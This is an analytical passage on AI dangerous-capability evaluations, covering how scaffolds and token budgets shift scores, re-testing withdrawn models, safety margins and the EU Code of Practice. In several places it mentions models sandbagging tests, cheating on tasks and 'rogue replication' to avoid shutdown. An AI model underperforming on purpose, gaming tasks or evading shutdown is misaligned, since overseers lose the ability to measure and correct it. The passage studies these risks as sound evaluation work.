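|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | Tools, room to reason, 20 attempts | Yes, GPT-4 Turbo | Up, from 0.05 to 1.00 |
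| InterCode-CTF | Better agent, more attempts, fewer tasks | GPT-4o yes, Gemini 1.0 no | GPT-4o up, from 26 to 78 of 85 tasks; Gemini 1.0 unknown |
| Commercial coding agents | Claude Code and Codex in place of METR's scaffolds | Yes, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | No significant change |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Mostly new tasks, also new software | 14 of 33 models | GPT-4 down, newer models up |
| AISI's hacking tests | 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Mainly recent models | Up, and more for newer models |
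| Biology trial | No published repeat | No | Unknown |
| Anthropic's 2024 tests | Anthropic found that it had left out basic techniques | No re-test disclosed | Unknown; in October 2024 Anthropic said it might have been slightly higher |

When testers re-ran a model and changed only the elicitation, its score usually rose or stayed about the same. The largest falls came from METR's revision, which mostly changed the tasks. Testers are more likely to re-test a model when they suspect the first test was poor, so the table can't show how often old scores are too low.

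Which option is best depends on the question. A forecaster wants the rate of progress. A developer choosing safeguards needs the present ceiling, meaning the most a model can do with today's methods, and an auditor wants to know about compliance over time, or whether a model still meets a condition that it met before. The options also differ in what somebody has to have kept:

| Option | Needs the old model? | Needs the old protocol? | Question it suits best |
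|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run the old model under the new protocol | Yes | No | Rate of progress with current tools |
| Keep the old score with its date and conditions | No | No | What testers knew at the time |
| Make a bridge run | No | Yes | Rate of progress under the old conditions |
| Keep a fixed protocol beside a best-effort one | No | Yes | Compliance over time, and the present ceiling |
| Link scores statistically | No | No, but needs many overlapping results | Long-run rate of progress |
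| Start a new series | No | No | Present ceiling |

### Re-running the old model

Re-running old models with current tools shows how they compare with new models for someone using them today. It also updates the estimate of the most each old model can do, which matters as long as people can still use that model.

Re-running many old models takes a lot of work. METR (2026) typically has a model attempt each of about 230 tasks eight times, or roughly 1,800 attempts per model. At that rate, the 14 models in its revision would have needed about 26,000 attempts. METR also warns on its tracker that limited capacity may lead it to skip some new releases, so time spent on old models can leave less for new ones.

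A re-run can mislead if the new scaffold suits only newer models. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared OpenCode, a complex scaffold, with the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode improved DeepSeek-R1's score only a little and DeepSeek-V3's and V3.1's by more. With the much stronger V4-Pro, the two scaffolds scored almost the same, 34.3 and 33.7. The study suggests that weak models can't reliably use a complex scaffold and strong ones can manage without it. An old model re-run in such a scaffold might get a low score because it can't use the tools, as happened when Project Zero tried Mistral's models in Naptime.

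The choice of scaffold can matter more for an old model than for a new one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects coding scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The comparison is rough because the older and newer models were run in different scaffolds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold changed the same model's score by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a wasteful scaffold that may do little harm with a generous budget could lower the score substantially under a token cap.

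Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to check whether the headline result holds, a precaution that takes little work. Testers also have to decide whether "the same protocol" means giving both models identical settings or spending the same effort on adapting the scaffold to each. Identical settings make the experiment easier to repeat, but equal effort is closer to what an attacker would do and less likely to handicap the old model.

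If the new scaffold lets an old model browse the web, the model may find solutions published after the original run.

### Keeping the old score

Keeping an old score takes little effort, and only the original result shows what a developer knew when it decided to release a model. If a better test two years later shows that the decision was wrong, it may still have been reasonable at the time.

People may keep quoting an old model's score as if it described AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit draw conclusions about "AI", although each study tested particular models. The odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

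Explanations of old failures can also go out of date. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examines its own earlier description of models from DeepSeek and Zhipu as "structurally" inaccessible. When its researchers later tried 11 current models on a simpler prompt, eight failed under a tight limit on output length but gave valid answers when allowed longer outputs. Something similar might explain the original failures, but the original test had not imposed that limit, and the researchers could not check because the models had been retired. They recommend dating every measurement and treating a ranking as specific to its date.

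### Making a bridge run

A bridge run tests a new model under the old protocol, so it doesn't require access to the old model. Once a developer has withdrawn a model, a bridge run is the only way left to compare it directly with a newer one.

The old protocol has to keep working, though, and that takes more than saving the questions. Some InterCode-CTF tasks, for example, stopped working when the internet resources they needed disappeared. Re-running one still-available old model also helps to check that the set-up behaves as it used to. Project Zero did this with Meta's prompt before adding Naptime.

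Even a working bridge run can give a strange answer if the old scaffold doesn't suit the new model. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. These are some of their results on the corrected version of the test:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
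|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |
| Claude Code | 92.3% | – |
| Codex | – | 94.9% |

With CORE-Agent as the common protocol, GPT-5.4 appears far behind Opus 4.6, but the two are about equal when each runs in its own developer's scaffold.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) still makes a good case for locking the scaffold when comparing models. It reports that adding one search tool raised coding scores by only 2.1 to 2.2 points, which was enough to change whether MiniMax 2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher. A locked scaffold prevents one model from having a tool the other lacks, but it may not bring out both models' abilities equally well. A surprisingly low bridge score therefore warrants a second run with a different scaffold.

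### Keeping two protocols

Evaluators can avoid choosing between re-running old models and keeping their scores by testing each new model twice, once under a fixed protocol and once with the best elicitation they can manage. The fixed-protocol scores show change over time, the best-effort score estimates the most a model can currently do, and the gap between the two shows how much the stronger elicitation adds for that model.

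When only the token budget differs, getting the second score can take almost no extra work, because evaluators can use the log of a long run to find the score at a smaller cap. But a different scaffold requires a second set of runs.

Each series misleads when people use it for the other's purpose. The fixed score will usually be below the ceiling, and the best-effort scores don't form a clean trend, because the testers' methods improve along with the models. Fixed protocols also sometimes change. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR modified its scaffold slightly for o1 and o1-preview, even within the original series.

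Accuracy on a fixed test also stops measuring progress once models solve nearly everything. Nadgir and colleagues argue for keeping such a test, since they found that agents with statistically indistinguishable accuracy on CORE-Bench still differed in cost and consistency. These differences matter for dangerous capabilities, because an attack that works every time for $5 is a bigger threat than one that works occasionally for $500.

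### Linking scores statistically

When the old model and the old protocol are both unavailable, or nobody can afford new runs, evaluators can try statistical linking, which compares models through shared tests. If one test has scores for models A and B, and another has scores for B and C, then B links A to C.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 published and internal scores. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

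score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Software then finds the values of C, D and α that fit all the scores best, usually within seconds.

The equation gives each benchmark a single difficulty, D, which stays the same no matter who ran the test or what elicitation they used. If testers gave newer models better tools, the benefit will tend to appear in the fit as extra capability.

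The invented scores from the start show how large this error can be. The old model scored 20% under the old protocol and the new one scored 70% under the new protocol. With α = 1, that is a capability gain of

ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 2.23.

If both models had used the old protocol, their scores of 20% and 30% would give a gain of 0.54 in log-odds. If both had used the new protocol, their scores of 35% and 70% would give a gain of 1.47. Linking the published scores, 20% under the old protocol and 70% under the new one, overstates the gain by about half relative to the new protocol and by a factor of about four relative to the old.

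Adding a term E for better elicitation, so that the score depends on C + E − D, doesn't solve the problem on its own. If every old model has been tested only the old way and every new model only the new way, raising E by 1 and lowering every new model's C by 1 would predict exactly the same scores, so no amount of such data could separate E from the new models' C. Testing some models both ways would separate them. Even then, using a single value of E assumes that better elicitation helps all models equally, and Naptime hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo.

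Ho and colleagues take some steps to limit the effect of differences in elicitation. Epoch uses consistent set-ups for its own tests, and they exclude agents heavily optimised for one benchmark. When a model has results under several settings, they use the best one, which is sensible for estimating a ceiling but favours models that many people have tried to elicit. They also acknowledge that scores often depend heavily on prompts, scaffolds and inference compute.

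When an estimate of capability combines many benchmarks, errors that affect only a few of them partly cancel, but an improvement in testing that affects all of them at once could look like faster progress. Ho and colleagues found that the growth of the best models' capability nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They place the change several months before the rise of reasoning models, and their method cannot rule out a contribution from better testing. In simulations with no real acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

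Linking works less well for dangerous capabilities than for general ones. It needs many models with results on several of the same benchmarks, but many safety tests are private. Only one of the 38 benchmarks, Cybench, is about hacking. A single capability number can't show that a model has become much better at hacking than at everything else, which is what an evaluator would most want to know.

### Starting a new series

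When a test has become too easy or has too many faults, evaluators may have to replace it. The new test best measures the upper limit of what current models can do, but evaluators can't continue the earlier trend unless they run some models on both tests.

The models chosen for re-testing should cover a wide range of ability. In METR's (2026) revision, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. If METR had re-tested only GPT-5 and applied the same correction to the first GPT-4, it would have raised that model's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 8.4. The actual re-test gave 3.5 minutes. METR's tracker keeps both series, so readers can at least see where one ends and the next begins.

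The best time to test old models on a new suite is before their developers withdraw them, as METR did with o1-preview and the first GPT-4.

### Access to withdrawn models

Evaluators often have less time for this than they might expect. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, checked 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the developer had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to do so within two years. Safety tests usually take less time to publish than medical papers, but they rely on many of the same models. These were the retirement dates as of July 2026:

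| Model | Where it appeared above | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Project Naptime | 24 September 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RE-Bench scores | 28 October 2025 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic's early-2024 report | 5 January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Time Horizon 1.1 | 19 February 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Project Naptime | Scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Scheduled for 11 December 2026 |
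| GPT-4o | InterCode-CTF | No date announced |

One version of a model can become unavailable well before the rest of its family. Wolfrath and colleagues list GPT-4 as available until October 2026, but METR had lost access to the March 2023 version by January. Wolfrath and colleagues also warn that a developer may change a model without changing its name, in which case a re-run would test a different model.

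Anthropic has promised to store the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise appears in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), as quoted by Häggström in *On model weight preservation*.

Outside testers can't use a retired model just because its weights are stored. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the company is only exploring ways to preserve access once that becomes cheaper. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research as one of the downsides of retiring models.

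The commitment still makes some valuable experiments possible. In its early-2024 report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic expected that it had substantially under-elicited the model. It could now run Claude 3 Opus in a modern scaffold and measure how much its scores change. But the commitment may not cover the versions used in the original tests. Developers often run dangerous-capability tests on special versions that don't refuse requests. These versions aren't publicly released, and Anthropic might not count testing as "significant internal use".

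Open-weight models have no retirement date because anyone can keep a copy, so they are the best candidates for long-term comparisons. A hosted copy may still disappear. By mid-July 2026, ten of the fifteen models in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* were no longer available on the service the paper used, including Gemma 3, whose weights Google had released. Somebody could run it elsewhere, but a different host may use different settings.

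### Whether auditors should require an unchanged test

Suppose a regulator certifies that a model meets some safety condition. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that if a developer can alter the system behind a name, nobody can tell from the name whether the certificate still applies. Auditors then have to either repeat the audit on a schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat the model as possibly uncertified.

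If test conditions stay the same and a model's results shift by more than chance would explain, the model has probably changed. Requiring the same conditions also prevents a developer from switching to a weaker protocol just as its models approach a threshold. *Silent Updates* (2026) includes questions for auditing providers, such as whether they repeat and republish safety evaluations when they update a model. Another is whether the old and new versions are available together for a while, which would let an auditor run both under the same conditions.

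One argument against keeping a test fixed is that tests contain mistakes, and some come to light only when models improve. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, and shortcuts in 20 of the tasks. Many of these problems were hard to find earlier because weaker agents never got far enough to run into them. An auditor who had banned all changes would have gone on marking some correct answers wrong and rewarding some shortcuts. Another argument is that developers can adapt their agents to a test they know they will face again.

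A more serious objection is that a dangerous model can pass an unchanged test. If the test had used CORE-Agent and set a limit of 60%, GPT-5.4 would have passed with 51.3%, while anyone using it with Codex could have reached 94.9%. A token cap that attackers have no reason to respect would create the same problem.

The objections are strong enough that an auditor shouldn't accept a low score on an unchanged test as proof of compliance. The test works better as an alarm, where a rise in the score should trigger a full assessment. A steady score doesn't settle whether the developer complies. The auditor separately requires a current best-effort test to compare with the threshold. If a task turns out to be faulty, the auditor can keep the series of scores intact by publishing the result with and without that task.

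### What testers need to record

All of these options depend on what the original testers wrote down. For a score to remain usable, they need to record:

- the exact model version, the date of the test, and whether the version had its refusals removed
- the version of the task set, and which tasks they left out
- the scaffold's code, prompts, tools and installed software
- the reasoning setting, token budget, time or turn limits, and number of attempts
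- the scoring rule, including how it treats refusals, crashes and cheating
- the result and token count of every attempt on every task, with the full logs.

Complete logs are the most valuable record to keep. With them, evaluators can apply a new scoring rule, drop a faulty task, calculate the score at a smaller budget or look for spurious failures without access to the model. Logs from dangerous-capability tests may contain working attacks or hazardous biological information, so developers can't always publish them, but they can still store them and show them to auditors.

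Published research falls a long way short of this list. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full text of about 4,760 papers for the settings that applied to the models tested:

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.2% |

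Reporting is improving slowly. The share of papers that gave every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Papers on medicine gave dates much more often (28%) than papers on coding (5%).

The audit covered academic papers on applied topics and used a language model to extract the information, so the rates for developers' own safety tests could be quite different. But it counted any mention of a setting, even a vague one, and didn't check for token budgets or the number of attempts, which had large effects on the hacking scores.

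Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist with three core items: the exact model version, the kind of capability claim the paper makes, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting the core items would take about two sentences. This would prevent many misreadings of old results, but it wouldn't be enough for a bridge run, which needs the scaffold and the tasks themselves.

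## What a weakly elicited result supports about a safety margin

Developers often justify releasing a model by pointing to tests that it failed. Written out in full, this argument from inability has five steps:

1. To cause a certain kind of serious harm, a person using the model, or the model acting alone, would need a particular ability.
2. A model with that ability would pass certain tests.
3. The model failed those tests.
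4. The testers drew out at least as much of the model's ability as anyone else could.
5. The model therefore lacks the ability, and releasing it adds little risk of that harm.

Step 4 concerns elicitation and is easy to leave unstated. If it is false, the model may have failed because of how it was tested, and step 5 doesn't follow.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) turns this argument into a template for safety cases about hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a developer has to show that the model can't help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer picks CTFs that represent the work, finds out how well apprentices do on them, and runs the model on the same CTFs.

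The template treats step 4 as a separate claim, which can fail because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). To show that they tried hard enough, testers use practice tasks to improve prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Outsiders then review the logs, and someone checks public leaderboards for better methods.

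Goemans and colleagues also list reasons why the claim could still be false. Other people may keep their improvements secret, and a state might have better training data, such as a private database of software flaws. They suggest handling both problems by setting capability thresholds conservatively, so that a model can do somewhat better in the real world than in tests without becoming dangerous. This works only if the margin is larger than the elicitation error, and a developer can't measure that error from the same tests.

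### How much a failed test should count

The AI Security Institute wants evaluators to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can't know when they have reached that limit, because there are "no principled methods to tell whether capabilities are being optimally elicited". More training or a new scaffold might turn any failure into a success. A model might also have some skill at several parts of a dangerous task and learn the rest from what it reads while working.

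I think they are right that a failed test can't prove inability. They also write that failure is not, on its own, strong evidence of it, and that depends on the test. Suppose that before testing there is a probability p that the model has the ability, and that the test would reveal the ability, if present, with probability d. If a model without the ability never passes, the probability that a model has it despite failing is

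p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, failing a weak test that would reveal the ability half the time lowers that chance to 11%. Failing a thorough test that would reveal it 95% of the time lowers the chance to 1.2%. A failure under weak elicitation is therefore some evidence that the model lacks the ability, but much weaker evidence than a failure under thorough elicitation.

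But nobody knows d. For Meta's original prompt, d seems to have been close to zero on writing working buffer overflow exploits, because GPT-4 Turbo finished none of the exercises when Project Zero re-ran that prompt but finished all of them with Naptime. A failure on such a test should have left the 20% almost unchanged.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that testers look for the score a motivated bad actor could plausibly reach with comparable effort, rather than the model's true limit. Further improvement is always possible, so there is no obvious place to stop. DeepMind says that putting in more effort than an attacker would is probably too conservative, and concludes that "it remains an open question how much elicitation effort is appropriate".

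Reviewers face the same uncertainty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores one developer 75% for matching its elicitation to attackers' efforts, but asks for details such as how much computing power the developer uses for fine-tuning.

### Misuse and autonomous action

The argument is more likely to work for misuse, because testers only have to find what people could get out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle if testers are better at it than attackers. Testers may have a version of the model without refusals, or be able to fine-tune it, when attackers can't. These advantages might be enough against amateurs, but a state could match or exceed them. If the weights are public or stolen, attackers have essentially the same advantages as testers.

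A well-resourced attacker may also have little reason to use the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a state may find it easier to use its own experts than to spend heavily on eliciting a model that is no better than they are. The state has more reason to use the model if it offers a new ability or makes attacks much cheaper.

The standard in step 4 is higher for a model acting on its own. Matching the effort of a human attacker isn't enough, because a model with its own goals might use abilities that no human tester had found. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Fine-tuning on examples of success can counter sandbagging where people know what success looks like, but they have no examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

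### Turning a gap into months

DeepMind notes that developers set safety buffers in effective compute, as Anthropic once did, or as a number of months. If a model's time horizon is h, the threshold is T, and horizons double every D months, the margin in months is

D × log₂(T/h).

The same formula converts an elicitation error into months of progress. On AISI's hacking tests, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the token budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. That sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, or about 12 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

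This is a rough figure, mostly because the doubling time also depends on the budget:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | Implied by AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens | About 7.5 months |
| 4.7 months | AISI's trend at 2.5 million tokens | About 12 months |
| 8 months | AISI's earlier estimate, from November 2025 | About 21 months |

The first two rows give different intervals. At the small budget, new models would take about 12 months to reach the 4-hour horizon that this model already has with more tokens. At the large budget, models on the trend would have passed 40 minutes about 7.5 months before this one reached 4 hours.

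When a developer claims a safety margin, errors in the time horizon and in the doubling time compound. If the threshold is 8 hours, the model measured with the small budget is 3.6 doublings below it, which looks like 17 months on that budget's trend. Measured with the large budget, it is one doubling below, or about 3 months on the faster trend.

A margin in months also applies to future models, which improve as developers train them. With the released model, anyone who pays for the larger budget gets the 4-hour horizon on the day of release, so the 12-month margin gives the developer no time to prepare safeguards for it.

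A buffer also doesn't guarantee a warning, because it relies on easier "precursor" abilities appearing some time before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that a better elicitation method could raise both at once, and the model would then go from showing no warning signs to being dangerous without anyone changing its weights.

### METR's conclusion about GPT-5, carried forward

Developers and evaluators usually build on earlier assessments when they assess a new model. In November 2025, METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on its earlier report on GPT-5. That report had found that "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a danger by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or through "rogue replication", in which a model gets and keeps the resources to run independently of people and avoids being shut down.

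METR called development incremental if the new model improves on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3, and if its architecture and what it can access stay much the same. METR admitted that this definition was circular. It limits how capable the next model may be, so that model has to be tested before anyone can tell whether the earlier conclusion covers it. METR said that in future it would define development by inputs such as time or computing power.

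METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 18% longer than the 2 hours 17 minutes it had measured for GPT-5. The increase from o3 to GPT-5 on the same version of the test was much larger, at 47%. Two months later, METR revised its tasks and put GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes. Comparing that figure with the old one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would make the newer model look less capable than GPT-5.

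METR also checked how far the result could be off:

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven problematic tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counted as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | About 5 h 15 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a different set of tasks | Under 1 h |

METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget it had used, and most of the benefit came from the first 5 million. Removing the problematic tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so those tasks had lowered both scores without affecting the comparison between them.

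OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and METR assumed this without verifying it. METR also had little time. It got its first version of the model on 4 November, learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the results, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

To assess risks from later models, METR extrapolated from past growth in time horizons. It allowed for OpenAI having had similar models internally 60 days earlier, and used the 97.5th percentile of the projections as a pessimistic estimate. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable variations of this calculation would stay below 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too low for catastrophe by either route.

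Twenty hours is 7.4 times the measured horizon. If METR's estimate were too low by a factor of six, as AISI's results were with the small token budget, the true horizon would be about 16 hours. That is still under 20 but leaves almost no room for six months of progress. At the top of METR's confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, a sixfold error would put the true horizon at 35 hours. METR's checks make an error that large unlikely, but the calculation shows how large an elicitation error would have to be to change the conclusion.

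METR relied on a second safety margin by treating benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents do in practice. This is compatible with calling a score a lower bound, because a model may be able to do better on a test than it did and still do worse outside the test. METR gives the example of agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

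This is also the best reply to Barnett and Thiergart on autonomous risk, at least for now, because a model that fails at messy everyday work is unlikely to have a much greater, undetected ability to act autonomously. It doesn't apply to misuse, which METR's report left out, because a skilled hacker can handle the messy parts and give the model only the work it does well.

The projection for OpenAI's models has held up under METR's standard scoring rule. In June 2026, two months after the projection period ended, METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours on the revised tasks. The estimate was 71 hours when METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, so whether the projection held up depends on how those attempts are scored.

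### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has rules on elicitation, margins, and relying on an earlier model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing the Code or in another way. The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission due a year later. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

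Signatories to the Code must test their most advanced models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant scenario and match the scaffolds and tools that people are expected to use. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' disclosures summarises this as a duty to match, although the Code sets matching as the minimum. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, about twice as long as METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

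Under the Code, a signatory deciding whether a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin that takes into account "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The signatory therefore can't treat the measured distance to a threshold as the real distance. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number or method for setting its size.

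A signatory also has to update its report on a model if it has reason to think that the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include new tools, an "increase in inference compute", and developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". Under this wording, a signatory could have to reassess a model because of a result like Naptime's, even if the model's weights hadn't changed.

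The weaker provisions concern "similarly safe or safer" models. If a new model qualifies, its developer can skip some requirements, including independent external evaluation. The new model has to meet three conditions when compared with a "safe reference model":

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- Its scores on "light-weight benchmarks" of general and dangerous abilities are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
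- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. However, a model also qualifies if its developer placed it on the market before the relevant chapter of the Code was published in July 2025, knows it well enough, and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have been tested to the Code's standard of elicitation.

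This exemption makes some sense, because a new model that is no more capable than one already on sale shouldn't add much danger. But two models with equal scores can differ greatly in what they can do with better elicitation. With Meta's prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same on buffer overflows, and a developer could reasonably have called the difference negligible. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored nearly five times as high.

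The Code offers some protection. The benchmarks must be state of the art as well as light-weight, and a signatory must allow for measurement error and missing information about the reference model with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. But the Code doesn't explicitly require testing both models under the same protocol or repeating the comparison under a stronger one.

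*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, describes an easier case. A developer trains three sizes of model, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If it shows that the largest is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra work to do for them. The developer is applying a conclusion about a stronger model to weaker ones of the same generation, tested with the same methods. Applying a conclusion about an old model to a new one is riskier, because newer models have often gained more from better elicitation.

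### Judging past releases in hindsight

A developer that released a model after a test that now looks weak can argue that the model was so far below the threshold that the error didn't matter, as an Anthropic employee did about the company's 2024 tests. *Safety Cases* (2024) supports the general idea that developers need a large margin if they argue a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, since it is hard to rule out that later scaffolds will make a model dangerous, even one as unlikely to cause a catastrophe as GPT-2. The paper rates this kind of argument as weak for future systems, because AI that can automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of those abilities.

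The argument that a model was too far below a threshold for weak elicitation to matter is convincing when there is evidence of that distance besides the weak test. Later models can provide it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate entry-level AI research. If that is right, Claude 3 Opus almost certainly couldn't in 2024, however badly Anthropic elicited it. This reasoning doesn't work for hacking and biology, because OpenAI has since rated a newer model "Critical" for hacking and "High" for biology. It is also weaker for narrow skills, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on some individual tasks.

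Another defence is that attackers at the time had no better methods than the testers. It is fair to judge a decision by what attackers could do then, but developers can easily assume that the best published method is the best there is. Project Zero had been working on Naptime for months before Meta published its low scores, and an attacker could have had a similar tool. The defence also doesn't cover techniques that were already well known, such as the chain-of-thought prompting that Anthropic left out of some of its tests.

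The observation that no catastrophe followed is the weakest of the three. If a released model created a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of two years without one. A quiet period can rule out a very dangerous model, but it can't distinguish a safe model from one that carries a small risk of enormous harm. Attackers may also not have tried to misuse the model, or not have known how to elicit its dangerous capabilities.

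### Models that stay available

All three defences concern the time of release, but the model may remain in use for years. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond to a better elicitation method by adding safeguards, limiting access or withdrawing the model. Goemans and colleagues include in their template one procedure for revising the safety case and another for taking the system offline in an emergency. They also note that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model.

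None of this works once anyone can download the weights, because the developer can't recall the copies and may not see what people do with them. Goemans and colleagues conclude that the safety case for such a model needs more foresight. In terms of the five steps, the testers' elicitation has to match that of everyone who will use the model for as long as copies exist, including people with scaffolds that nobody has written yet. A weak result, such as Llama 3's in Meta's hacking tests, is particularly poor support for the claim that it does. A closed model that its developer has retired is much less of a worry, unless somebody has stolen the weights.

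DeepMind warns that a new elicitation technique could reveal that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards, and cites Naptime to show how large the gains from better elicitation can be. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a benchmark, but did not show that the model had crossed any developer's threshold. No published re-test appears to have found an earlier model to be over a threshold that its developer had said it was below.

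That is only mildly reassuring, because few people have re-tested old models against safety thresholds. Project Zero and Palisade used public benchmarks that had no safety threshold, and developers rarely publish re-tests of released models. Many thresholds also describe an ability in words rather than setting a score, so even a much higher score might not settle whether a model had crossed one.

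GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed as Critical for hacking, solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Sol's failure on a test that Astra passed is better evidence that Sol was the less dangerous model than a low score on an older test would be. But it doesn't show that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold, because AISI didn't design the range to measure that threshold and a better scaffold might have helped Sol.
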